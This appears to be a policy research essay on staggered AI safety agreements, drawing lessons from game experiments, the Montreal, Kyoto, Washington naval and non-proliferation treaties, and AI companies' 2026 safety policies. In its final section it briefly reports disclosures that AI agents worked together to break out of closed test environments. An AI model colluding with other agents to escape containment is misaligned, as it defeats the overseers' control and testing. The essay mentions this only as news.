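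Early contributions by rich players predicted success. In round four, the first in which they had a choice, rich players gave an average of €3.17 in groups that went on to succeed and €2.06 in groups that failed. Over rounds four to six, they gave €9.83 in successful groups and €6.67 in failed ones.

The link may not be causal, because the rich players chose how much to give, and those in successful groups may have been more generous throughout. Early gifts also count towards the target, but this explains only a fairly small part of the link. The three rich players in a successful group gave about €9.50 more in the early rounds than those in a failing group, while failing groups missed the target by an average of €27. Most of the difference therefore came from later gifts by the rich or from gifts by the poor.

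The rich players in successful groups also kept paying more after their early contributions. By the end, rich and poor had each paid about €20, including the €12 that the computer had taken from the poor. Over the seven rounds in which players chose their own contributions, the rich paid close to €3 a round and the poor a little over €1. An AI agreement that followed this pattern would give the leader a stricter duty throughout. Tavoni and colleagues did not test a grace period that ended in equal duties.

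Rich and poor players also disagreed about what was fair. After the game, 90 per cent of the poor players agreed that the rich should contribute more, but only 62 per cent of the rich players did.

Poor players sometimes give more than their fair share. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a version of the game in which they did so and every group avoided the disaster. Players started with between €20 and €60 and faced a 90 per cent risk of losing everything if their group failed. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* also reports disproportionate contributions by the poor. The level of risk probably explains some of the contrast with Tavoni and colleagues. At 90 per cent, poor players had good reason to make up for rich players who gave too little, because they would almost certainly lose everything if their group failed. A follower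 may likewise accept more than its share of a safety duty, but only if it believes that the disaster is likely and would affect it too.

The collective-risk game breaks the task into small steps, so no player can lose more than €4 in a round before seeing what the others did. None of these experiments compared small steps with a single large payment, so they do not show how much the small steps helped.

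All these players knew exactly how much they needed to give. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports that fear of crossing a known threshold makes cooperation almost certain, even if players are unsure how bad crossing it would be. When they are unsure where the threshold lies, cooperation collapses, because no player can tell whether its own contribution will make the difference. AI developers face this second kind of uncertainty, since nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before it becomes catastrophic. A tripwire written into an agreement would give them a common target, but each would know that the real danger might begin earlier or later.

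The players were also spending their own winnings, whereas executives answer to investors, and governments answer to voters or a ruling party. In Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016), *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, representatives played the collective-risk game for groups that could re-elect them or vote them out. The groups favoured representatives who used extortion, which in such games means holding back so that others have to make up the difference. An executive who volunteers to take on a duty first may therefore have trouble keeping the job, even if the arrangement would benefit everyone.

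### A race with a prize for the winner

A player who gives generously in a public goods game loses some money, but an AI developer that makes a similar sacrifice might lose the whole race to a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han included this risk in the experiment described earlier, in which the main analysis covered 338 of the volunteers. A safe move took a player forward one step, and an unsafe move one and a half. The player who got further won a prize of 100 units, and players who tied split it, while a single round paid at most 2.4 units.

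The winner risked a setback that would wipe out its earnings, and the chance of this depended on the share of its moves that had been unsafe. This made a small amount of unsafe play very profitable. Over nine rounds, two players who were always safe would tie and get 59 units each. If one made a single unsafe move and the other did not respond, the first would win outright. With the maximum risk set at 60 per cent, that move carried a 7 per cent chance of a setback and left the player with about 103 units on average. At a maximum of 90 per cent, the chance was 10 per cent and the average was about 99.

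This may explain why the higher maximum did not make players more careful. Danger did affect their choices, since they acted unsafely more often when the maximum was only 10 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han added this condition after seeing how people behaved in the other two. A safety agreement could face the same problem if a developer could win by acting unsafely once, at the right moment.

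In the main analysis, the strongest predictor of an unsafe move was an unsafe move by the rival in the previous round, after which the odds were about 2.3 times as high. This pattern is consistent with reciprocity, but also with some pairs being more reckless than others from the start. When Fernández Domingos and Han used their preregistered method, which allows for such differences between pairs, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

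If developers copy each other in this way, a leader may find it hard to keep testing during its rival's grace period. But neither player in the experiment had made a promise, and a leader that had agreed to the grace period might not see the rival's untested releases as a breach.

### Role-play among states and companies

Players in the experiments above could see what everyone had done, but players in the game studied in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) could hide what they did. The paper draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game, held between 2020 and 2024. Most sessions had eight to twelve players in four teams. Two teams played states, usually the United States and China, and two played technology companies. Each turn, the teams divided their research effort between projects and chose up to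 two policy actions, without knowing what the others had chosen. They could keep either secret. A facilitator then decided what happened, and dice usually settled whether the most advanced AI was safe.

The teams often tried to negotiate near the end, when such AI was close. Under that pressure, they usually failed to find terms that satisfied both states, and one side often broke the hurried agreements they did sign. One team, playing Microsoft, signed a treaty not to advance AI until the necessary safety research was complete, then kept advancing it in secret. Players also stole model weights or research secrets in many sessions. A follower that can do this during its grace period benefits from the leader's work as well as from the leader's delay.

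Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the best outcomes came from recognising the problem early, building trust over years and signing treaties with strict verification. But teams that took strong action on safety in the first turns sometimes shifted their attention to other goals later. If the follower has a long grace period, the leader could do the same before the follower's duty begins.

They also came to believe that a good outcome often requires an agreement that guarantees the independence of states with opposing political systems. This fits Roussel and colleagues' model, in which a follower is more willing to pause when losing the race would harm it less.

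This evidence is weaker than that from the experiments. The paper reports the recollections of three facilitators, who had also designed the game and decided the results of players' actions. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions, and they do not report how many agreements the players made or broke. They also did not run some sessions with staggered duties and others with equal ones, so the game cannot show which design players would have kept.

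## The record of treaties with unequal or staggered duties

Treaties can show whether a government will keep an unequal promise for twenty years, which experiments with students cannot. However, there are few such treaties, and they differ in many ways at once. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer gave developing countries a delay with an end date, while the Kyoto Protocol on climate gave them an exemption with no end date. The Washington Naval Treaty set a different limit for each navy. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows some states to have nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest. In the two environmental treaties, the leaders are the industrial countries, which did most of the early damage and took on duties first, and the followers are the developing countries.

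### Montreal's ten-year delay

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam, destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrial countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and developing countries by 2010 (Yang, 2024, *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*).

The delay was supposed to last ten years. In 1990 the parties set the final date at 2000 for industrial countries, and therefore at 2010 for developing ones. Industrial countries then found the change easier than expected and brought their date forward from 2000 to 1996, which widened the gap to fourteen years.

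The parties have since used the same structure for two groups of CFC substitutes. HCFCs damage the ozone layer less than CFCs do, and HFCs do not damage it but do warm the climate.

| Gases | Industrial countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Freeze in 1989, none from 1996 | Freeze in 1999, none from 2010 |
| HCFCs | Freeze in 1996, almost none from 2020 | Freeze in 2013, almost none from 2030 |
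| HFCs | First cut in 2019, 85% cut by 2036 | Freeze in 2024 or 2028, cut of 80% by 2045 or 85% by 2047 |

Developing countries also had to make their cuts in steps. They had to halve their CFC use by 2005 and cut it by 85 per cent by 2007, so a country that did not intend to complete the phase-out would have shown it years before the 2010 deadline.

Under the original wording, given in UNEP's *Article 5*, a developing country could delay its cuts only while it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person each year. This limit was generous to large countries. China, with about 1.2 billion people, could have used about 360,000 tonnes a year, several times what it did use. Countries also had an incentive to use more before their cuts began, because the cuts started from a country's average use in 1995 to 1997. Each extra tonne used in those years increased its later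 allowance, up to the per-person limit.

### What brought China in

The 1987 Montreal Protocol offered developing countries a ten-year delay, but it committed members only to "facilitate" aid and access to substitutes. The delay alone was not enough for China or India, which joined in 1991 and 1992, after the parties agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund. Money may not have been the only reason they joined, because members also began banning CFC imports from non-members in January 1990, with a ban on exports to them due in 1993.

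The amended *1987 Montreal Protocol* (1987) requires the Fund to cover developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of giving up the controlled gases. Industrial countries pay for the Fund. If members cannot agree on how to run it, a decision needs a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of each group, so neither group can control the money alone.

The treaty also protects the followers if the leaders do not pay. A developing country that cannot meet its duties because money or technology has not arrived may notify the secretariat. The other members must then meet to consider the problem before they can begin non-compliance proceedings against that country.

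A developing country that joined the treaty could keep buying CFCs until its own limits began, and producers in industrial countries could exceed their limits somewhat to supply it. A country that stayed out lost those suppliers. The trade ban on each gas covers any state that has not accepted the controls on that gas, even if it belongs to the treaty. Members may exempt such a state if it reports its data and meets the limits anyway.

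Three other clauses of the treaty are relevant to defection. The first required at least eleven parties, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, before the treaty could take effect. Under the second, a country that joins late must immediately meet every duty that already applies to the founders, apart from the delay for developing countries, so it gains nothing by waiting. Under the third, a member can give notice of withdrawal only after four years of "assuming" the first CFC duty, and the withdrawal takes effect a year later. If a developing country assumed that duty when its own freeze began in 1999, it could not leave during the delay or for five years afterwards, which would prevent it from joining for the benefits and leaving before it had to limit its CFCs. If it assumed the duty on the day it joined, the clause gives much less protection against this. No country has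 left, so nobody has had to settle which reading is correct.

### The illegal CFC-11

Members report their own production and trade to the secretariat, and no international inspectors visit the factories. Scientists discovered the most serious breach from atmospheric measurements.

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers used mainly to make foam. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found that the gas's concentration in the atmosphere fell steadily from 2002 to 2012 and then fell half as fast. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes (plus or minus 5,000), or a quarter, although governments had reported almost no production since 2006.

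Changes in the upper atmosphere might explain half of that estimate at most. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by 50 per cent, which happened in simulations only if emissions rose. In Hawaii, air with more CFC-11 also began to contain more of other industrial gases, and winds had carried that air from eastern Asia. Old foam in demolished buildings would have released the gas too slowly to explain the rise. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was making CFC-11 without reporting it.

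In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used measurements from South Korea and Japan to locate much of the source of the global rise in emissions. Emissions from eastern mainland China were about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and most of the increase came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. The whole increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Rigby and colleagues could not tell where the rest came from because large parts of the world have no suitable stations.

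Meanwhile, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, had been talking to Chinese foam makers. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) reports evidence that eighteen companies in ten provinces were using CFC-11. Companies told the investigators that CFC-11 made better foam and was typically about $150 a tonne cheaper, according to PlasticsToday's *Surge in atmospheric CFC-11 levels points to illegal Chinese use*. One factory kept a stock of the legal alternative "just for show" when inspectors came.

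Yang cites EIA's explanation that the timing reflects a rise in the price of HCFCs, the legal foam gases. China tightened its fire and energy standards for buildings in 2012 and began to phase out HCFCs in 2013. Both changes raised HCFC prices, and some companies went back to CFC-11. If EIA is right, the HCFC phase-out, the next duty in the sequence, made it more profitable to break the earlier ban on CFC-11. A staggered agreement that adds duties over time could create the same incentive.

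The Chinese government first rejected the accusation. At a meeting in July 2018, its delegate said that EIA had relied on unreliable sources and harmed an industry's reputation. By November, China was calling its own system for monitoring these gases "extremely weak", and inspectors had visited 1,172 companies. The government describes its campaign in UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019). Officials destroyed two illegal factories in 2018 and another in 2019. They also put supervisors in all sixteen plants that produce the main raw material as a by-product. Producers of a related gas offered informants up to 500,000 yuan.

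The penalties were small. Six companies paid a total of 1.4 million yuan, or roughly $34,000 each. A company saving $150 a tonne would recover that after about 225 tonnes. Inspectors found only 43 tonnes of CFC-11 at the illegal factories, while emissions from eastern China had been thousands of tonnes a year above their earlier level.

Worldwide CFC-11 emissions nonetheless fell by about 18,000 tonnes from 2018 to 2019, returning to roughly their level before the cheating, and emissions from eastern China also fell. The producers may have expected worse penalties or lost their raw material. Foam made in those years still holds somewhere between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11, which will leak out slowly.

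In this case, the follower's duty had been fully in force for about three years when companies began to break it on a large scale, and roughly five more years passed before anyone published proof. There is no good evidence that the Chinese government ordered or wanted the cheating. It had joined the treaty, reported and accepted money, but it either did not know what its smaller companies were doing or did not try hard enough to find out.

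By 2018, other governments could no longer take back the delay, but they could still withhold money. Yang reports that Japan warned it might be hard to keep supporting the Fund at the same level if developing countries were still producing CFC-11. Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production* adds that including the Fund in the parties' review made either financial penalties or more help with the cost of compliance possible. It is hard to know how much this mattered to China compared with the embarrassment. Still, the other members could apply this pressure only because support continued after the duty began. The episode also left doubts about the next round of cuts. In a briefing to the parties, EIA (2025) pointed to weaknesses that the parties' own reviews had found in the treaty's institutions.

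### Kyoto and the leaders who refused

The UN climate convention of 1992 contains the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. Under it, every country has a duty to protect the climate, but richer countries should do more and act sooner, because they caused most of the past emissions and can better afford to cut them. The Montreal Protocol had already followed much the same principle, though not under that name.

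The convention listed the industrial countries in an annex. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, these countries accepted targets that would together bring their emissions about 5 per cent below the 1990 level during 2008–2012. Developing countries had no targets, and they could run projects that reduced emissions and sell the resulting credits to countries that needed them.

Governments expected developing countries to take on more later, but the Kyoto Protocol set no date or income level at which they would. China overtook the United States as the largest emitter before the first target period began and still had no target.

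In July 1997, months before negotiators finished the Kyoto Protocol, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against signing any agreement that bound industrial countries unless developing countries also took on limits "within the same compliance period". The senators objected to the staggered timing in particular, and their wording left room for weaker limits on China and India that began in the same period. The resolution also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, so a simultaneous start might not have been enough. President Clinton's administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush abandoned it in 2001.

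The Kyoto Protocol had a minimum-participation clause too. The treaty could take effect only when the industrial countries that had ratified it accounted for 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States accounted for 36 per cent of those emissions and Russia for 17, so once the United States refused to ratify, the others could not reach the threshold without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. A clause that protects first movers from starting alone can give a late mover a good bargaining position.

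Kyoto's checks were stricter than Montreal's. International teams reviewed the emissions figures that each industrial country reported, and a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a further 30 per cent of it. But countries still had to negotiate the next period's targets, and a country could refuse to accept one.

Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol before it could be penalised for missing its target. It had promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below the 1990 level, but by 2009 they were about 17 per cent above it. In December 2011 it gave the required year's notice, and it was out by the time the first commitment period ended. The environment minister said that staying would have cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars, mostly to buy credits, and that a treaty without the United States and China could not work. Their absence was probably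 not the only reason Canada left, because a change of government in 2006 had also weakened its interest in the target.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, developing countries were the followers and had no binding emissions targets. The defections came from the developed countries, which had to act first. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada withdrew from it. Japan and Russia met their first targets but declined to accept new ones for the second period.

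### Why Paris dropped the two lists

The 1992 lists stayed almost unchanged as the world economy changed. South Korea, Singapore and several Gulf states became as rich as many industrial countries but kept the duties of developing ones. A country could be moved to the other list only with its consent, and few had any reason to give it.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 has no such lists. Every country sets its own target, reports on its progress and submits a new target every five years. The agreement keeps the principle of differentiated responsibilities but qualifies it with the words "in the light of different national circumstances". Industrial countries should lead with economy-wide cuts and must provide finance, while developing countries should move towards economy-wide targets over time. This arrangement let the United States, which had refused to ratify Kyoto, join alongside China.

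The Paris Agreement did much better than the Kyoto Protocol at getting countries to join. The tradeoff was that each country has a legal duty to have a target but not to meet it, and the committee that oversees compliance cannot punish anyone. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Because the agreement does not impose a demanding duty, its record cannot show whether countries would keep one.

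### Five battleships to three

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited weapons, so a country that accepted a lower limit than its rivals gave up some of its power. Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to keep the total weight of their battleships in the ratio 5:5:3. France and Italy each accepted a little over half of Japan's share. The five governments scrapped ships and agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years.

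Japan had asked for 70 per cent of the American total and settled for 60. American codebreakers were reading its diplomatic messages, so the American delegation knew how far Japan would compromise. Japan also accepted because its navy was taking nearly a third of the national budget and the United States could easily have outbuilt it in an open race. In return, Britain and the United States promised not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific. With no large enemy base nearby, a smaller Japanese fleet could still be the strongest in its own waters.

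The battleship limits held for about fourteen years, but the navies competed in cruisers instead. The treaty capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons but did not limit their number, and soon all three navies were building cruisers of the maximum size. The London treaty of 1930 closed this gap by limiting cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan got a better ratio in most of these, and equality in submarines, but its naval officers were furious that their government had accepted an inferior share again.

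The treaty had no inspections. Governments reported the sizes of their new ships to one another, and Japan and Italy both understated some of them. Battleships take years to build in shipyards that others can watch, so no country could have built a secret fleet, and the false figures did not determine whether the treaty lasted.

Japan ended the treaty openly, giving the required two years' notice in December 1934, and was free of the limits from the end of 1936. When it gave notice, its navy had already begun to design the Yamato, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty allowed. By then the army had seized Manchuria in 1931, Japan had announced that it would leave the League of Nations, and officers who hated the ratio had pushed aside those who had accepted it. After these political changes, Japan might have left even if the treaty had given it an equal share. But the ratio gave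 opponents of naval limits a grievance that any voter could understand, and the treaty set no date for the ratio to end.

### Two classes of nuclear state

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, assigns duties according to whether a state had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that had done so (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons. Every other member promises never to acquire any, and because the date is fixed, none can later join the five.

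In return, the other members have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The second promise makes the treaty a kind of staggered commitment in which the followers go first, because their duty began when they joined and the leaders' duty to disarm has no deadline. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the 1980s to about 12,000, largely because of agreements between Washington and Moscow and the end of the Cold War, but none of the five has given up its weapons. In 2017 more than 120 states, many of them tired of waiting for the five to disarm, voted for the text of a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons.

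Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. At first they concentrated on sites that governments had declared, but after the 1991 Gulf War they learned that Iraq had run a large weapons programme at undeclared sites. Many members have since accepted wider inspections, though these remain voluntary.

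North Korea came closest to being the follower that takes the benefits and then leaves. It joined the treaty in 1985, when the Soviet Union was offering it power reactors, but did not allow full inspections until 1992. Inspectors soon found that it had probably made more plutonium than it had declared. In 1993 it gave the required three months' notice of withdrawal, then suspended the withdrawal one day before the notice ran out. Under a deal the following year, the United States supplied fuel oil and promised help with two new reactors in return for a freeze on plutonium production. The deal collapsed after American officials accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea withdrew in January 2003, claiming that it owed only the one remaining day of notice, and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

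Aid given in exchange for a freeze, and stopped when the freeze ended, delayed the plutonium programme by about eight years. It did not change what the government wanted, and the reactor and much of the material were still there when the deal ended.

Only North Korea has left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and all have nuclear weapons. India said it would not accept a permanent division between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. Most members have kept their promise, but the treaty's permanent inequality deterred some of the most important states from joining.

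### Delays, permanent inequality and money

| | Montreal | Kyoto | Washington | Non-proliferation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties and dates | Industrial countries from 1989, developing ones from 1999 | Industrial countries only, 2008–2012 | All from 1922, with unequal shares | Non-nuclear states on joining; no deadline for disarmament |
| What followers received | Delay, money, technology, continued supply | No target, income from credits | Limits on Western bases in the Pacific | Peaceful technology, a promise of disarmament |
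| Checks | Countries' own reports; scientists measured the air | International review of countries' own figures | Exchange of information, no inspections | Inspections of non-nuclear states |
| Who broke it or left | Companies in eastern China, to save money | The United States stayed out; Canada left to avoid the cost | Japan, over its inferior share and its wider ambitions | North Korea left to build weapons; Iraq and others cheated |

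Montreal has the best record of the four, and it is the only one in which the followers' delay ended and nearly the same duties then applied to everyone. This fits the idea that governments will accept a temporary disadvantage more readily than a permanent one. A minister in an industrial country could tell manufacturers that their foreign competitors would face the same ban on a known date, and China never had to accept a permanently lower status. Neither the American Senate in 1997 nor the Japanese navy in 1934 could expect equal terms later.

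Treaties with permanently unequal duties can last for years. Japan kept to its battleship limits for fourteen years, and for more than fifty years most non-nuclear states have kept their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Salib's claim that China will never accept second place in AI is therefore stronger than this history supports. Japan accepted second place when the alternative was an open race that it expected to lose, and when it gained some security in return. It stopped accepting second place after a change in who governed the country.

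These cases offer little support for a delay on its own. Montreal's first text included a delay backed by little more than a promise of help, and China and India did not join. Followers readily joined Kyoto, which exempted them from any duty to cut, but the exemption had no arranged end and contributed to the United States staying out. The delay that worked, in Montreal's later version, came with funding for as long as followers were cutting and a loss of trade for countries that stayed out. Because Montreal combined these with steps, a ceiling and cheap substitutes, we cannot tell from this one success which of them a staggered agreement could do without.

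### High compliance with easy duties

A more general difficulty in learning from treaties that countries kept is that states choose which treaties to write and join, and they tend to choose duties that require little change. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) makes this argument. A government that promises to do what it would have done anyway will comply perfectly, and the treaty will have changed nothing. The paper argues that a treaty should instead be judged by how far it moves a state from what it would have done without one, which it calls the depth of cooperation. Deeper treaties give members more to gain by cheating, so they need stronger enforcement. A long list of shallow treaties that members kept without enforcement therefore does not show whether a deep one would survive without it.

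Under the Kyoto Protocol, Russia promised only to keep its emissions at the 1990 level. Its industry had collapsed with the Soviet Union, and by the end of the 1990s its emissions were more than a third lower, so it could have increased them by half and still complied. Canada's target required real cuts, and Canada withdrew. The United States never ratified the protocol. The countries that stayed to the end of the first period all complied, some by buying credits, but that record leaves out Canada and the United States, for which the protocol would have been hardest.

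Downs and colleagues were arguing against *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), which holds that states mostly intend to keep the treaties they sign. On this view, states negotiate terms that suit their interests, their officials build routines around those terms, and nobody constantly recalculates the benefits of cheating. When states break a rule, it is usually because the text is ambiguous, because they lack the means to control what happens on their territory, or because a duty takes time to carry out. Punishment then uses a lot of resources without addressing the cause, and clear rules, open reporting and practical help will achieve more.

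Chayes and Chayes's view offers an answer to the selection problem. If governments choose duties that suit them, that is partly because they learn what their interests are by negotiating, and a modest first treaty can lead to a stricter one. The Montreal Protocol began in 1987 with a plan to halve CFCs and became a complete ban within three years. Judged by its first text alone, it would have seemed much shallower than it turned out to be.

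Both sides could cite the CFC-11 case. The Chinese government mostly lacked capacity, with weak monitoring and thousands of small companies to watch, and it responded with laboratories, training and portable detectors, much as Chayes and Chayes would have advised. But the companies were responding to incentives. They cheated when the legal gas became more expensive and stopped when inspectors and police arrived, as Downs and colleagues would have expected.

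Staggered treaties add another selection problem. A follower can hardly break a duty that has not started, so every year of its grace period counts as a year of compliance. China joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991 but did not have to freeze its use of CFCs until 1999. During those eight years it had little to comply with beyond reporting and a loose ceiling, so its record did not show whether it would keep its main commitment. A follower's compliance should be measured from the end of its grace period, and the same would apply in an AI agreement.

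### What an AI agreement could copy

Several of the Montreal Protocol's clauses would need little change in an AI agreement. The agreement could cap a follower's computing capacity during the grace period, provided that negotiators set the cap as a fixed quantity close to what the follower already has. The follower's eventual limit should not depend on how much computing it uses during that period. Followers that join late should get no extra time to comply, and the notice period for withdrawal should begin only after a follower's own duty does. Leaders could release support in instalments that continue for years after that duty begins.

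Kyoto shows the risk of naming the followers in a list, because China remained without duties after it became the largest emitter. A threshold that applies to any developer that crosses it, like those in the American and European laws on AI, would avoid this problem. It would also be wise for the original text to set the date when the followers' duties begin, because the leader's legislature is likely to ask for that date before approving the agreement.

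The naval treaties show that when a limit covers only part of what makes a rival strong, competition shifts to what the limit leaves out. This happened with cruisers, which negotiators took eight years to bring under limits. If an agreement caps the size of AI training runs, developers may put their effort into better algorithms, or into giving existing models more computing time to work on each problem. They would probably exploit such a gap much faster than navies did.

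The availability of substitutes for CFCs was the Montreal Protocol's greatest strength, and it is where the comparison with AI is weakest. A company that gave up CFCs could buy another gas, make nearly the same refrigerator and sell it to the same customers, and chemical companies could profit from selling the substitutes. By the time developing countries had to change, others had developed the new methods and worked out many of their problems. A company or government that wants a more capable AI system for the capability itself has no comparable substitute. Money can pay for a factory's new equipment, but it is hard to see what sum would compensate a state that believes it is giving up military superiority.

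Continuing to use CFCs for ten years also gave developing countries no chance to overtake industrial ones. An AI leader that grants its rival a grace period, however, may let that rival overtake it. In the two treaties that dealt directly with military power, the leaders offered Japan and the non-nuclear states promises and technology, but did not risk giving them time to catch up.

This difference depends on the type of duty. A requirement to test models, report accidents or protect model weights from theft lets a developer keep its capability but makes it spend more on safety. The leader's experience can also lower the follower's costs, much as happened with the substitutes for CFCs. A limit on capability is more like the battleship ratio. A cap like the one in the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* would also resemble the nuclear cut-off of 1967, because the developers who were ahead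 when it began would stay ahead.

The time available to detect cheating may be the hardest condition to reproduce in an AI agreement. The CFC-11 cheating lasted about five years before scientists published proof. The ozone layer could withstand it because the damage builds up slowly and the gas left a trace in air that anyone could sample. In Gan's example, a follower needs twelve months to catch a halted leader, so an AI agreement that took five years to detect cheating would do so long after the race had ended.

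## What AI companies did when a rival moved first or fell short

AI companies have no treaty with one another, but some have written down what they will do if a rival gets ahead, catches up or skips precautions. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, one of the leading developers, also took several safety steps on its own and urged the others to follow. Its rivals had promised nothing in return, so their response shows how much a leader's example alone influences other developers, but not whether they would comply with a binding commitment.

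### Promises that depend on a rival

The oldest of these promises is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most paid work better than people. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, the company promises to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

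In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader cuts corners because the second team is close behind, so a second team that dropped out would let the leader take every precaution. Under its Charter, OpenAI would stop competing with a rival that was both fast and careful. OpenAI would judge both, and speed is easier to demonstrate than care. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that the Charter gives no measurable test of either. If companies were only months apart and one had an even chance of success within two years, its nearest rivals would probably have almost as good a chance, and each could claim to be the project that the others should help.

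OpenAI may no longer intend to keep the promise in its Charter. *Our principles*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), sets out the ideas that now guide the company but does not repeat the promise, as Euronews (2026) noted. Altman expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve safety problems before going further. He does not withdraw the promise, but a rival would be unwise to rely on it.

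Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the other developer's.

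This resembles retaliation in a repeated game. A follower that skips safeguards to save time gains less if the leader then relaxes its own. But a follower that doesn't mind weak standards everywhere loses little, and the public faces two poorly guarded systems instead of one. The leader is required to stay above its rival, but that still lets its standards fall to just above the lowest in the field. If every careful company had the same clause, one careless company could cause them all to drop to that level.

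Anthropic's equivalent policy used to include a promise to pause if the company could not make its models safe enough. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that promise and made its restraint depend on having a significant lead over its competitors. Leaders in the race models are similar, in that they can take precautions in proportion to their lead. A follower can therefore end Anthropic's restraint by catching up, whether or not the follower is careful. Anthropic's lead also shrinks as it holds back. If it were four months ahead and lost one month of its lead for each month of delay, the policy would stop requiring restraint before the fourth month was over.

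In June Anthropic said it expected to slow down or stop temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier also did so "in a verifiable manner" (quoted in Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). This condition protects Anthropic from stopping alone, but it also lets any rival block a pause. Tech Trenches dismissed the statement as "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival would always refuse.

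Clauses like these would interfere with a staggered agreement. In the opening case, the follower may release untested models for a year. Under OpenAI's framework, such a release could permit the leader to lower its safeguards, and under Anthropic's policy, the follower's progress during that year could end the leader's restraint. The agreement would have to suspend these clauses until the follower's duty began. Otherwise the leader could abandon its duty within months without violating its published policy.

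### Endorsements in September, evaluators in October

Amodei published his first essay on pacing at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that three competitors replied that day. Elon Musk, who runs xAI (now SpaceXAI) and had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. That evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but thought the details needed work.

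Altman had already been moving the same way before Amodei's essay, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that a leader can pull its rivals along. The day before the essay appeared, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had used a recent staff meeting to discuss coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. Siddiqui links the change to warnings from former researchers, resignations, and disclosures that AI agents had worked together to break out of closed test environments. Altman had also told *Fortune* on the Friday that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

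Political pressure pushed in the same direction. The midterm elections were less than two months away, members of Congress wanted to act, and Senator Sanders was campaigning to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it had not chosen. All the companies faced this pressure at once, so their leaders might have said similar things even if Amodei had written nothing.

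An endorsement commits a company to little, as some people pointed out at the time. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman said the shift towards safety would require some sacrifice but would be worth it.

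Rivals copied the embedded evaluators more directly than any other step. Anthropic committed to them on its own, and OpenAI then promised a similar scheme. At the end of September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with no legal force. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord's central pledge as a partnership with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The pledge committed Meta, whose chief was not among the four who had endorsed pacing on 12 September, to outside scrutiny but not to slower development. The same is true of xAI, despite Musk's enthusiasm.

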